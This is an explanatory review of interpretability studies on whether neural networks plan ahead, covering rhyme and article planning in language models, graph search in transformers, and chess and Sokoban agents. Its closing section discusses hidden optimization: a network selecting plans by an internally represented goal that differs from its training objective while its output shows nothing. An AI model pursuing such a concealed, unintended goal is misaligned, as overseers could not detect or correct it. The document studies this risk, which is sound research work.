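The words between the two rhymes are better evidence, because only a model that plans should choose them to suit the ending. Maar and colleagues tested this by removing the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then having the model complete what was left, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". The original line ended with "trick", to rhyme with "brick". If the model had chosen the earlier words in the line to lead to that rhyme, they should make a word with the same sound likely even without the first line.

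In all 23 models, the original rhyme returned more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other rhymes appeared. This version of the test involves no steering, so it is the study's best evidence about what models do on their own. When the researchers ran the same test on lines that the models had written under steering, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original rhyme did with ordinary lines. In one example, steering Gemma 2 9B towards -ight changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

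A model that improvises its rhymes could also pass this test, because it can keep adding words until a rhyme fits. For example, it might write "bathed in golden" without having prepared for "light", then end the line with "light" because it rhymes with "night". Given only "bathed in golden", the model would probably write "light" again. The topic could have a similar effect, since a first line about night may lead to a second line in which "light" is likely anyway. Comparing the result with other rhymes doesn't rule out either explanation.

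Hanna and Ameisen ran a stricter test on 985 first lines that Qwen3 32B had written. At the end of each line, they set the features for its rhyme sound to −3 times their normal strength and the features for another couplet's rhyme sound to 7 times their normal strength. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of couplets. Without steering, the 14B model rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time.

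The researchers then removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, and had the steered model complete each. If the steered words had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after them, but it did so about equally often after either line. Steering had changed the words before the rhyme, by more than random variation in the larger models, but those changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. Jacopin cites this study as a reproduction of rhyme planning, but it reproduced only forward planning.

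The two studies probably disagree about backward planning because their tests differ. Model size can't explain the disagreement, since both studies tested Qwen3 8B and 14B. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the remaining words could suggest a rhyme, and even a slight preference would show. Hanna and Ameisen kept both the first line and the steering, which already pushed the model strongly towards the new rhyme. In a hypothetical case, a line's wording might raise the chance of a certain rhyme from 2 to 6 percent when nothing else favors that rhyme. That increase would count as success in the test by Maar and colleagues but might not be visible under strong steering.

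The models may therefore adapt their wording slightly, without planning the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen's results for the two larger models give some support to this, and in some couplets they found that the models prepared a few words ahead. In Qwen3 14B, for example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

The researchers tested such features by strengthening them while models continued simple children's stories. In one continuation, "saw a cat and started to follow it" became "saw a cat in the night". But only about 10 percent of the 14B model's outputs used the intended word in a coherent sentence whose wording had changed to suit it.

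### Preparing an article or a verb

Planning is easier to detect when a later word determines the form of an earlier one. Hanna and Ameisen gave models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Qwen3 14B chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", which is far more common in English.

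The models had features for the planned noun before they wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in examples a model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in examples it had got wrong, while multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect where the right answer was "a", so the features seem to matter mainly when a model has to depart from its usual choice.

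To test whether the noun features raise the score of "an" directly, the researchers changed them again while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through intermediate features, including ones that promote "a" or "an". This is good evidence of both forward and backward planning, although the planning reaches only one word ahead.

Another task shows that a model can get a later word right without preparing for it. The prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1". Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters could work out the number but mostly failed to use the verb that agrees with it, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". Models with 8 billion or more parameters always used "is" when it was correct.

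The ability doesn't extend equally to other languages. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model chose "la" in more than 60 percent of the cases that needed it, and changing the noun features had little effect. Chinese uses different measure words for different nouns, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". On ten Chinese examples, replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another produced the expected measure word 20 percent of the time in the smallest model and 52 percent in the largest. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task.

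Maar and colleagues report a broader result for the choice between "a" and "an". They used pairs of nouns such as "elephant" and "whale" and, near the end of a question, steered the model from one noun towards the other. In all 23 models, this made the article that fits the other noun more frequent in the answers. Even the smallest models showed this effect, although Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models never chose "an". The two results are compatible because steering can make "an" slightly more likely in a model that always chooses "a" without steering.

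The steering experiment also doesn't show why the article changed. Answers to questions about elephants use both "elephant" and "an", so the average difference between these questions and questions about whales may contain a direction for each word. Steering could then change the article without any influence from the noun. Hanna and Ameisen's experiment is stronger on this point because they changed features for the noun itself and tested how the effect reached the article.

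In one experiment that partly addresses the problem, Maar and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys were left when 4 out of 7 were lost. Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93 percent of its answers and "1" in 58 percent. When they put "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone had not caused the wrong number. This was one of their most successful examples. On average, steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 in only 9 percent of cases.

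### Rhyme information at the line break

Researchers changed Claude's rhyme by intervening at the line break. Ma and Rui asked whether open models also store the rhyme there and whether they use it. They first trained probes to predict the last word of the second line, which was eight tokens ahead on average. These probes did much better than similar probes in ordinary text, which predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

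The first line alone greatly narrows down which words can end the second, so Ma and Rui also trained probes at the first token of the second line. The advantage of probes at the line break over these probes grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, the line-break probes had no clear advantage in models of up to 8B, but they did in the largest models.

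To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui took five pairs of prompts whose first lines have similar meanings but end in different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at the line break from one prompt into the other and sampled 20 completions per pair. Because the paired words mean nearly the same thing, a change of topic is less likely to explain any change in rhyme here than in the steering experiments.

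Copying the line break's activations at all layers produced the other rhyme in 67 percent of completions from Gemma 3 27B, compared with at most 7 percent in the 13 other models. Yet in two of those models, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, a probe could decode the rhyme from the line break's activations. Copying the last word's activations instead produced the other rhyme in about three quarters of their completions. These two models seem to use the information at the last word rather than the copy at the line break.

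In Gemma 3 27B, the place that matters changes from layer to layer. Copying the last word's activations works in the early layers and loses most of its effect around layer 30 of 62. At about the same depth, the line break becomes important, with a peak of 63 percent at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 with a two-step experiment:

1. They changed only the last word's activations and recorded what the five heads then wrote at the line break.
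2. They ran the original prompt again and inserted only those outputs.

This produced the other rhyme in 57 percent of completions, nearly as often as replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only five prompt pairs, but the experiment shows that these heads carry information from the last word to the line break, where it influences the rhyme.

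Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break works well in Gemma 3 27B. It works in Gemma 2 9B too, which Ma and Rui didn't test. In that model, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" becomes active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when no rhyme is due. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature isn't active at the line break, and steering there has no effect.

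Jacopin tested a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, on prompts of three lines of verse that were identical except for the last word of the third line. The model had to write a fourth line that rhymed with the third. Jacopin copied the activations at the line break from one poem into the other, at every layer, and the model wrote 1,260 lines.

Only 11 of these lines ended in the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 when Jacopin left the activations alone, a difference within the range of chance. The model kept its original rhyme in about 30 percent of lines with or without the change. If the line break had determined the rhyme, several hundred lines should have changed. The activations at the two line breaks differed, so they contained some information about the third line's ending, but it had no clear effect on the rhyme.

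The experiment would be more convincing with a similar replacement at the last word, where 13 of Ma and Rui's 14 models responded more than at the line break. If the rhyme clearly changed, that would show that the method can redirect this model. The experiment's result still agrees with Ma and Rui's findings for small Gemma 3 models, in which replacing the line break had almost no effect.

### Features that write a word at once

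Before that experiment, Jacopin tried to repeat the Claude intervention with word features from open cross-layer transcoders. The main prompts ended just before the rhyme word. Jacopin suppressed features for words with the natural rhyme, injected a feature for a different word, and repeated this at every token of the prompt.

The injection worked practically only at the end of the prompt, right before the model had to produce the rhyme. At best, the injected word reached a probability of 48 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 85 percent in Llama 3.2 1B, but it stayed below 1 percent in the Qwen3 models. Changing the line breaks had no effect on the rhyme at any of the eight strengths Jacopin tried.

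The position of the effect is weak evidence about planning, because when Jacopin injected random features, they also tended to promote their own words most at the last token, though much less strongly. An output direction added at the last token has a short path to the next word, but if it is added earlier, attention heads have to carry it forward before it can affect the rhyme.

Jacopin's method of finding the features makes this more likely. Lindsey and colleagues had traced back from a finished rhyme. Jacopin had no tool for that and instead searched for features whose output promotes a particular word, which favours features that make a model write the word immediately. The feature injected into Gemma 2 2B came from layer 22 (counting from 0) of the network's 26, so only three later attention layers could carry its effect to other tokens. A feature from layer 16 had more layers ahead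 of it but still worked mainly at the end of the prompt.

None of the features Jacopin suppressed was active at the token where the intervention worked. Setting an inactive feature to a negative value pushes the activations in a new direction rather than removing a plan. The experiment therefore differs from the one on Claude, which suppressed a "rabbit" feature that was active at the line break.

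Jacopin then ended the prompt at the line break and let the models write the whole last line. Injecting "around" at the line break made Gemma 2 2B begin 703 of 720 lines with that word. Many of these lines still had their original rhyme, as in "Around the town, she went about." The number of lines with the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but this count included lines that just repeated "around" at the end. Excluding lines that contained the injected word, the number fell from 17 to 0.

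The injection that controlled the first word of the line thus had no lasting effect on the rhyme. Jacopin concludes that these experiments didn't recover a plan at the line break, but doesn't claim to have ruled one out. A plan could depend on features that the search missed. This is less likely for Gemma 2 2B, where Jacopin replaced all activations, because that test doesn't depend on finding the right features. Jacopin didn't run this test on the other three models.

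### Why a steered rhyme may not be a planned one

Steering adds information to a model's activations and tests whether later computation can use it. Suppose a model can use a sound stored at the line break but never normally stores one there. Adding the sound -ight there could still make the model write "light" at the end of the next line. This would show that the model can follow a plan researchers supply, but not that it makes plans on its own.

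The interventions differ in how far they depart from the models' ordinary operation. Hanna and Ameisen raised sound features to seven times their usual strength, which may produce a state that never occurs in normal writing. Maar and colleagues derived their vectors from real differences between first lines, so the vectors reflect information that the models store. But a vector from the last word may contain only the sound of a word the model has just read. Ma and Rui copied complete activations that the model had produced, so they did not have to choose a strength, but those activations came from a different prompt. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the line break may influence the rhyme only when researchers insert new information there.

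Maar and colleagues tested this more directly by preventing later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the line break, the last word of the first line, or both. The model rhymed poorly only when they blocked both, although the words of the second line led up to the rhyme best when they blocked neither. The line break is therefore not essential for the rhyme, even though replacing its contents usually changes the rhyme. The model seems to normally use both sources, and each can largely make up for the loss of the other.

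Comparisons between models also depend on the strength of steering. Jacopin points out that the steering vector, before multiplication by 1.5, has a length of 4 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116 in Gemma 2 2B. This difference could distort the comparison of 23 models, but the lengths alone don't show that it did, because ordinary activations also differ in size between models. The relevant measure is the vector's length relative to those activations.

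When Jacopin repeated the method, steering reduced rhyming in Llama 3.2 3B but increased it in Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin used a layer about 80 percent of the way through each network, whereas Maar and colleagues chose the best layer for each model, typically an early one for the last word. Jacopin's result shows the method is sensitive to the choice of layer, but it doesn't refute the original finding.

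### What size does and doesn't explain

Larger models rhyme better, and in Hanna and Ameisen's tasks they also prepare better for later words. But the line break becomes important abruptly as models grow. In Ma and Rui's experiment, replacing the activations there produced the other rhyme in none of Gemma 3 12B's completions and in 67 percent of Gemma 3 27B's.

Size alone can't explain this, because Gemma 2 9B responds to steering at the line break while the larger Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B don't. Something about the design or training of certain Gemma models probably matters, but Ma and Rui don't know what.

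Further training to follow instructions has mixed effects. Maar and colleagues found that it improves rhyming and most of their planning measures. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models without this training were much worse at choosing "is", but those with at least 1.7B parameters were better at choosing "an". They suggest the difference depends on how closely each task resembles the training data.

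Of the open models in these studies, Gemma 3 27B comes closest to the Claude result. It uses the line break, and steering there also changes the words leading up to the rhyme. But in most of these experiments the researchers changed a sound, whereas Lindsey and colleagues changed a particular word.

Maar and colleagues ran several experiments with particular words but describe only one. After a first line ending in "tight", they steered the models at the line break towards either "night" or "light". As with "rabbit" and "habit", a stored sound can't explain a preference between the two. Steering changed the probability of the target word by up to 50 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B and up to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. This suggests that the larger model can use information about a specific word at the line break, but the published test covers a single first line and doesn't show how often the model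 stores a specific word there without steering.

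## How much look-ahead fits into one forward pass

A model can take more reasoning steps by writing more tokens, but within one forward pass it has only its fixed stack of layers. Leela's look-ahead seems to end at about seven moves, and the Sokoban agents needed extra internal steps to plan through a long corridor, but neither result shows how much look-ahead could fit into a single pass.

A mathematical proof can show what a network of a given depth could compute with the right weights, but training may never find those weights. Even a network that learns to solve the problem may use a different method from the one in the proof, so researchers still have to examine its internal computations to find out which method it uses.

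### Steps in sequence and steps side by side

The layers run in order, so their number limits how many dependent steps fit into a pass. But each layer processes all positions in parallel, and some calculations that look sequential can be parallelized this way.

Suppose a prompt lists, in random order, links from A to B, B to C, and so on up to I. A network could find the end of the chain from A by following one link at a time, which takes eight lookups in a row. It could also look up every letter's successor in the same layer. In the next layer, it can copy the successor stored at B to A, which connects A directly to C, and connect C to E in the same way. Each further layer doubles the distance, so four layers can cover eight links and five can cover 16.

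Most of this work is wasted, because the network computes what lies beyond every letter before it has determined which letters matter. It also needs room to store a result for each letter, which is easy with nine letters but not in chess. If each player has 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 810,000 possible four-move lines, and Leela has only 64 squares to store information in. It can't compute the second half of every line in advance, so it would have to ignore most lines or follow them more slowly.

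A longer prompt gives a network more positions for work done side by side, but no additional layers.

### A transformer that climbs a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees, which are linked nodes whose branches never rejoin. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node tree, then names a goal at the tip of a branch and the root where the path starts. Wherever the tree forks, the transformer has to determine which branch contains the goal before it writes the next node. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new ones.

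A path down the tree involves choices, but the path up doesn't, because each node has only one parent. The transformer makes use of this:

1. In layer 1, an attention head copies the upper node of each link to the position of the lower one, so that a single position holds the whole link. The goal also reaches the last position, where the transformer will predict the next node.
2. In each later layer, a head at the last position finds the parent of the node it has reached and copies it there.

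The five layers after the first can therefore climb five links. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output for a different tree, in which the same node lies the same number of links above the goal. If the head carries only the identity of that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five links, the transformer kept almost all of its performance. This is better evidence than a drop in performance after damaging the head, because it confirms what information the head carries.

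For longer paths, the transformer also climbs from several other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as the commas in the prompt, and later joins the ones that overlap. Replacing the stored information with information from another tree didn't affect paths of up to four links and hardly affected five-link paths, but it significantly affected longer ones.

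The last two layers also raise the scores of the current node's children that have further branches, and lower the scores of leaf nodes. This heuristic lets the transformer make an informed guess when the goal is too far away to reach by climbing.

Of the experiments on transformers covered so far, this one gives the most complete account of look-ahead in a single pass. It supports claim 3, because the transformer derives its next step from nodes further along the route. It doesn't show that the transformer compares alternatives, since a tree has only one route to each goal. The transformer also learned only this task, and the researchers analysed only prompts that list the links from the tips upwards. A language model might solve the same puzzle differently.

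### What depth allows in principle

In most graphs, routes can rejoin, form loops or end in dead ends. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, designed transformers that can search such graphs by moving from node to node and writing down each move. The transformer normally goes to a neighbour it hasn't visited and turns back when there is none. Before each move, it also checks whether the target is within a certain distance. With k layers, where k is at least 3, this look-ahead horizon is

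$$L=1+2^{k-3}$$

A network with k layers has a horizon of 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ links, counted from the current node to the target and including the link to the next node. Layer 1 collects the links, and layer 2 records which nodes are one link away. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the distance covered, and the last layer outputs the move. Six layers therefore give a horizon of 1 + 2³ = 9, and ten layers give 1 + 2⁷ = 129.

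The check gives only a yes or no for each neighbour. The transformer takes the first neighbour that passes, in a fixed order, even if another is much closer to the target. With a horizon of 129, it could start on a route of 100 links when another neighbour would have led to the target in three.

The design also needs more numbers at each position as the graph grows, because each position has to record which nodes are reachable. The formula is therefore of little use for chess. It would give a horizon of 4,097 for Leela's 15 layers, but each node in a chess search is a whole board state, and no network could store a list of them all.

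Ma and Sojoudi don't prove that training would produce this look-ahead. Their learning result covers a two-layer transformer with its first layer fixed in advance. It trains on written records of searches, including dead ends and backtracking, and learns to search graphs it hasn't seen. In each pass it chooses one move and writes it down, then reads it back later. This shows that training can teach a transformer to search in writing, which is a different ability from looking many steps ahead before writing anything.

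Writing out intermediate steps can greatly reduce the number of layers a transformer needs. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can climb a tree from the goal to the root if it writes one node per forward pass. To give the path from root to goal, it first writes the path from goal to root and then reverses it. By contrast, the six-layer transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues climbs as many as five links before it writes its first node.

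### What training finds

A transformer may learn a shortcut even when it has enough layers for a general algorithm. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide whether two nodes in a graph are connected if the graph's diameter, the largest distance between connected nodes, is at most 3^L. Three layers can therefore handle a diameter of 27.

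Whether a transformer learns the algorithm depends on the graphs it trains on. Graphs within its range tend to teach it the algorithm, while larger ones favour a heuristic based on how many links each node has. When Ye and colleagues limited training to graphs within range, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm. Harder training problems can therefore make a network worse at looking ahead, because a shortcut is the best it can do on problems that don't fit into one pass.

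The kind of graph also matters. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers were almost perfect on grids but generalized poorly on graphs made of separate chains. The paper suggests that a network can represent a grid as a simple map and read the connections from the nodes' positions on it, and that separate chains have no equivalent map. If so, high accuracy on grids would not show that the network follows links.

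In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) gave small transformers the harder task of choosing the next node on a route to a goal in a graph with several branches. They measured difficulty by how many steps ahead a network has to look to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. If the right route has ten links but every wrong branch ends after two, looking two steps ahead is enough.

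Ordinary random graphs usually require only one or two steps of look-ahead. A transformer trained on these graphs did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead, although its training included such cases. Saparov and colleagues therefore constructed training graphs in which all look-ahead distances were equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million such examples was nearly perfect on new graphs with up to 41 nodes. Another transformer, trained on distances of up to 12 steps, could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

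The researchers then traced which attention operations mattered for the answer. They found that the transformer stores, for each node, a set of other nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges some of these sets into larger ones. This algorithm explained almost all the examples they analysed, and the same method didn't find it in an untrained network. The sets grow more slowly than they could, probably because the transformer had more layers than it needed.

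A network would be searching if it extended several branches in this way and took the one that reaches the goal. However, the tracing method checks only whether the sets along a correct route are joined, so it doesn't show how the transformer rejects the wrong branches.

With eight layers, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. A lack of layers can't explain this, since eight doublings could cover 256 steps and the graphs had only a few dozen nodes. Making the transformers wider didn't reliably help. Saparov and colleagues also let transformers write out their search step by step. Three layers were then enough for every graph size they tested, but training still became harder as the graphs grew.

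They conclude that larger models trained in the standard way will not learn to search robustly. That is a strong conclusion to draw from tiny transformers trained only on graphs, and they acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently. The experiments do show that a model with enough layers for search may still not learn to use them for it.

### A chess network set to a higher rating

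Maia-3 is a chess network that imitates human players. It takes a rating as part of its input, so the same weights can play like a beginner or an expert. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this to test whether stronger play relies on later layers.

Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the logit of a chosen move changed. If m with the index ℓ is the total change from removing the heads in layer ℓ one at a time, the average depth is

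$$D=\frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{7}\ell\,m_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{7}m_\ell}$$

For example, if only layers 2 and 6 mattered, and mattered equally, the average depth would be 4. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth for moves that fork the king and queen increased at every step. In total, it rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks.

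The other results don't support the conclusion that the network looks further ahead when it imitates a stronger player. Quiet moves also came to depend on later layers, as did blunders that leave a piece open to capture, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. Litman then measured how much further a puzzle's solution shifted than the network's best other move. The difference was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. If longer look-ahead caused the shift, it should be larger for longer mates.

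The blunders are also evidence against the explanation that the shift only reflects greater confidence in good moves. They shifted to later layers even though the network became less likely to play them. A higher rating therefore changes where in the network the computation happens, but the deeper heads may be applying more specialized knowledge of the current position.

### Answers without written reasoning

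*Think Fast* (2026) measures what language models can solve without chain of thought. It reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for a problem that the model solves 50 percent of the time. This horizon doubles about every 373 days (95 percent confidence interval 167 to 691 days). Extrapolating the trend gives a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028, with a range of 4 to 30 minutes. Working back at the same rate gives roughly two or three minutes for the middle of 2026. The horizon is growing at about half the rate estimated earlier for models that use chain of thought.

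These minutes don't measure the number of successive steps in a pass. A person may spend several minutes on a calculation whose parts a network can do in parallel, or on a fact the network has stored. An answer of several tokens also takes several passes.

*Think Fast* therefore uses a second unit, the number of reasoning tokens that the model o3-mini needs to solve the same problem. The horizon in these tokens doubles about every 437 days and reaches about 3,700 by 2028. But o3-mini may write out steps that another model can skip or do in parallel, so the token count doesn't measure the number of successive steps either. The two trends show that models can solve longer problems without writing out their reasoning, but not how they do it.

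Recalling one fact in order to find another is a simpler case, and researchers have traced part of its mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model can take two dependent steps without writing out the first, but the intermediate result is a fact about the question rather than a future step, so the experiment shows serial reasoning without look-ahead.

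#### Planning problems with and without reasoning

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems. The models answered directly, after written reasoning, or with files for recording the states they had explored.

The researchers fitted statistical models to the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best simple explanation used two abilities, with the chance of a correct answer given by

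$$p=\sigma(\theta_1-b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2-b_2)$$

Here θ is a model's level on each ability, b is the question's difficulty for that ability, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two results, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. For example, results of 0.9 and 0.2 give a chance of only 18 percent.

One ability covers single steps, such as working out which actions are possible now and what they would change. Larger models were better at this, and written reasoning helped. The other covers the whole problem, such as working out which situations can ever be reached and which conditions every successful plan must satisfy at some point. Neither size nor written reasoning helped much with this. For seven of the eight models that could use the files properly, the files gave no overall advantage over ordinary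 written reasoning.

A lack of layers therefore can't be the only reason the models fail at reachability questions, since writing out their reasoning would have given them more steps. These questions are also harder than the graph tasks. The prompt in a graph task lists every link, while in a planning problem the model receives rules for actions and has to work out the possible states itself. However, the results come from fairly small models and don't show how the strongest current models would do.

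Huang and colleagues also trained probes to read from the models' activations whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for the models' own judgements. Some failures may therefore occur because the models don't use information already present in their activations, as in the chess puzzles where Leela finds the right move in a middle layer and later layers discard it. The probes may also have scored higher because they learned part of the task themselves.

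### Good tic-tac-toe moves without a visible strategy

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to solve completely. They rewarded the models for correct moves, and the best model's share of optimal moves rose from 8 to about 76 percent. It did nearly as well on boards it hadn't seen in training, so it hadn't simply memorized the answers.

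The researchers then looked for seven kinds of information about the board, including whose turn it was and whether the player had a guaranteed win or needed to block. They scored their probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both before and after training, the probes perfectly identified whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. For the strategic situation, they scored 0.69 before training and 0.68 after, and a more powerful probe scored 0.75 and 0.73. Training made the model play much better but did not make information about strategy easier for the probes to read.

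The model also doesn't seem to work out each position. When a board is turned by 90 degrees, the best move turns with it, yet the model chose corresponding moves only about 57 percent of the time. When the prompt showed the board as a grid of characters instead of describing it in words, the model's accuracy fell from 73 to 44 percent. Nagar and Tan conclude that training taught the model to better use information already explicit in the prompt.

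These results are weak evidence against internal search. The model writes a short piece of reasoning before each move, so it doesn't have to choose the move in one pass. The probes read its activations at the end of the prompt, before it writes any reasoning, and would miss anything it works out later. They also tested for particular facts about the board, not for the opponent's next move or the position after it. A search could use that move and position without storing a label such as "must block".

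To find where the model's choice takes effect, the researchers copied activations between pairs of boards with different best moves, at the position where the model gives its answer. Copying at layer 25 of 28 made the model play the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without copying. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. By layer 25, the answer position holds information that determines the move, but the model may have computed that information at earlier positions, including those of its written reasoning.

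The model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide. In one example, the model wrote that a move would force its opponent to block and then lead to a win. The move was optimal, but the model described the board incorrectly in the same text.

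## Whether internal look-ahead amounts to hidden optimization

A system that answers at once might have compared several plans first, and it might have compared them by a goal that nobody intended. Most of the safety interest in learned look-ahead comes from this possibility. The argument for concern has five premises:

1. Training on prediction, imitation or reward can produce look-ahead.
2. Look-ahead can select among several options.
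3. The selection can serve a goal that the system represents.
4. That goal can differ from the one used in training.
5. The output need not show any of this.

Each premise is about what can happen, so one clear example would establish it. But a dangerous hidden optimizer would need all five premises to hold in a single system, and nobody has shown that for any network in the chess, Sokoban or rhyme studies.

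### Training can produce look-ahead

This premise has the best support, because the main cases cover three kinds of training. The Sokoban agents learned from reward, Leela learned to match the results of a search, and Claude first learned to predict text. None of this training directly rewarded a network for representing a future step. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimization mainly in systems more advanced than existing ones, and thought researchers would need an artificial setup to produce it sooner. The Sokoban agent from that year learned to plan when trained on an ordinary reward, although it may not meet their definition of an optimizer.

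Language models may also learn to plan because they predict text written by people, who plan. A poet who chooses the rhyme first writes a different line from one who improvises, so a model may have to do something similar to predict poems well. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour may require a model to reason about optimization, and that the model could then use the same machinery to optimize for itself.

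The main objection is that looking ahead is unusually useful in chess and Sokoban, and training on other tasks may produce only heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues point out that developers often use vastly more computation to train a model than to run it, which favours doing the work in advance. They also describe a problem they call reachability. Training changes the weights in small steps, and roughly every step has to improve the results. An algorithm that helps only once it is nearly complete is therefore hard to reach, which may partly explain why Saparov and colleagues' transformers often failed to learn search.

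Some planning procedures are useful long before they are complete. A Sokoban network that can extend a route by two squares avoids a few mistakes, and one that can extend it by four avoids more, so training can improve the procedure gradually. Nobody knows whether a general-purpose planner could develop the same way. The experiments don't measure how much of a language model's ordinary behaviour depends on look-ahead.

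### Look-ahead can select among options

The best example of selection is again the Sokoban agent, in which two routes for the same box suppress each other until one wins. Jenner told Filan about an unpublished test on a few chess puzzles with two winning first moves. When the researchers interfered with one of the moves, Leela still evaluated the position as winning. When they interfered with both, the evaluation fell by more than the sum of the separate effects.

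Jenner interpreted this as a sign that the network takes something like the maximum of the two lines:

$$v=\max(v_A,\,v_B)$$

Here v is the value of the position, and the other two terms are the values of lines A and B. A search would work this way, because a player needs only one winning move. But if the test measured the predicted chance of winning, simple addition could have produced the same pattern. Suppose each winning line adds 3 to the log odds of a win, starting from zero. The network predicts a 99.8 percent chance of winning when both lines are intact, 95 percent when one is, and 50 percent when neither is. Losing one line lowers the prediction by about 5 percentage points and losing both lowers it by 50, even though the network has only added up favourable signs. The evaluation would fall in two equal steps if it were measured in log odds.

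A network could also look ahead without selecting among lines. Jenner describes one that follows a single promising line and, if the line turns out badly, plays a safe move chosen by a heuristic. He strongly suspects that Leela does sometimes compare lines, but he couldn't turn his anecdotal evidence into a systematic experiment.

The difference between these two procedures may matter less for safety than it seems to. A system that follows one plan at a time, drops it when it predicts a bad outcome and forms another is also choosing its actions by their consequences. The Sokoban agent does this when it abandons a branch of its route because of a wall. Jenner's hypothetical network doesn't, because it never evaluates the consequences of the safe move. It is unknown whether language models are more like the Sokoban agent or Jenner's network. Claude represents "rabbit" and "habit" at the same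 time, but no experiment shows that it works out where each would lead.

### The selection can serve a represented goal

Support for this premise is mostly theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that pressure towards short programs could favour a search with an internal objective. They give the example of humans, who evolved brains that search for ways to achieve aims, unlike plants, which rely on ready-made responses to their environment.

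Even if Leela searches, it may not need to represent its goal. It has played for the same goal throughout its training, so storing that goal separately from its methods of reaching it would be of little use. Jenner expects any search in Leela to be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics, and says the search could run without any representation of the objective of winning. The Sokoban agent's fixed tendency to build routes from target squares is a similar case.

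A language model's goal, by contrast, changes from one prompt to the next. A model that helps with a poem and then with a tax form needs some representation of what it is supposed to achieve. In one small example, the transformer that finds paths through trees copies the goal node from its prompt and works back from it. In another, Claude worked back from an answer that a user had suggested.

These goals come from the prompt and disappear with it. The argument for concern needs a criterion that persists across situations and that the system applies whether or not anyone asks for it. Nobody has located and changed such a criterion in a chess network or a language model. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume search provides enough structure for coherent objectives, and write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. A network might search well and still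 apply different criteria in different situations.

A compact goal would be dangerous if it were wrong, but people checking the system could read it and perhaps replace it. They would have no single place to look for a goal spread over thousands of heuristics.

### The goal can differ from the trained one

In the earlier example of the maze with red doors, call the reward for reaching a door the base objective and a reward for reaching anything red the alternative. As long as all the doors are red and nothing else is,

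$$O_{\text{base}}(s)=O_{\text{alt}}(s)\quad\text{for every training situation } s$$

Further training on such mazes cannot separate the two objectives, because both reward the same behaviour there. Which one the agent learns depends on other things, such as which is simpler for the network to represent. Hubinger and colleagues call a system pseudo-aligned if its own objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not in all other situations. They call the task of closing this gap the inner alignment problem. Even if that problem were fully solved, the objective that developers write down might not be what they want.

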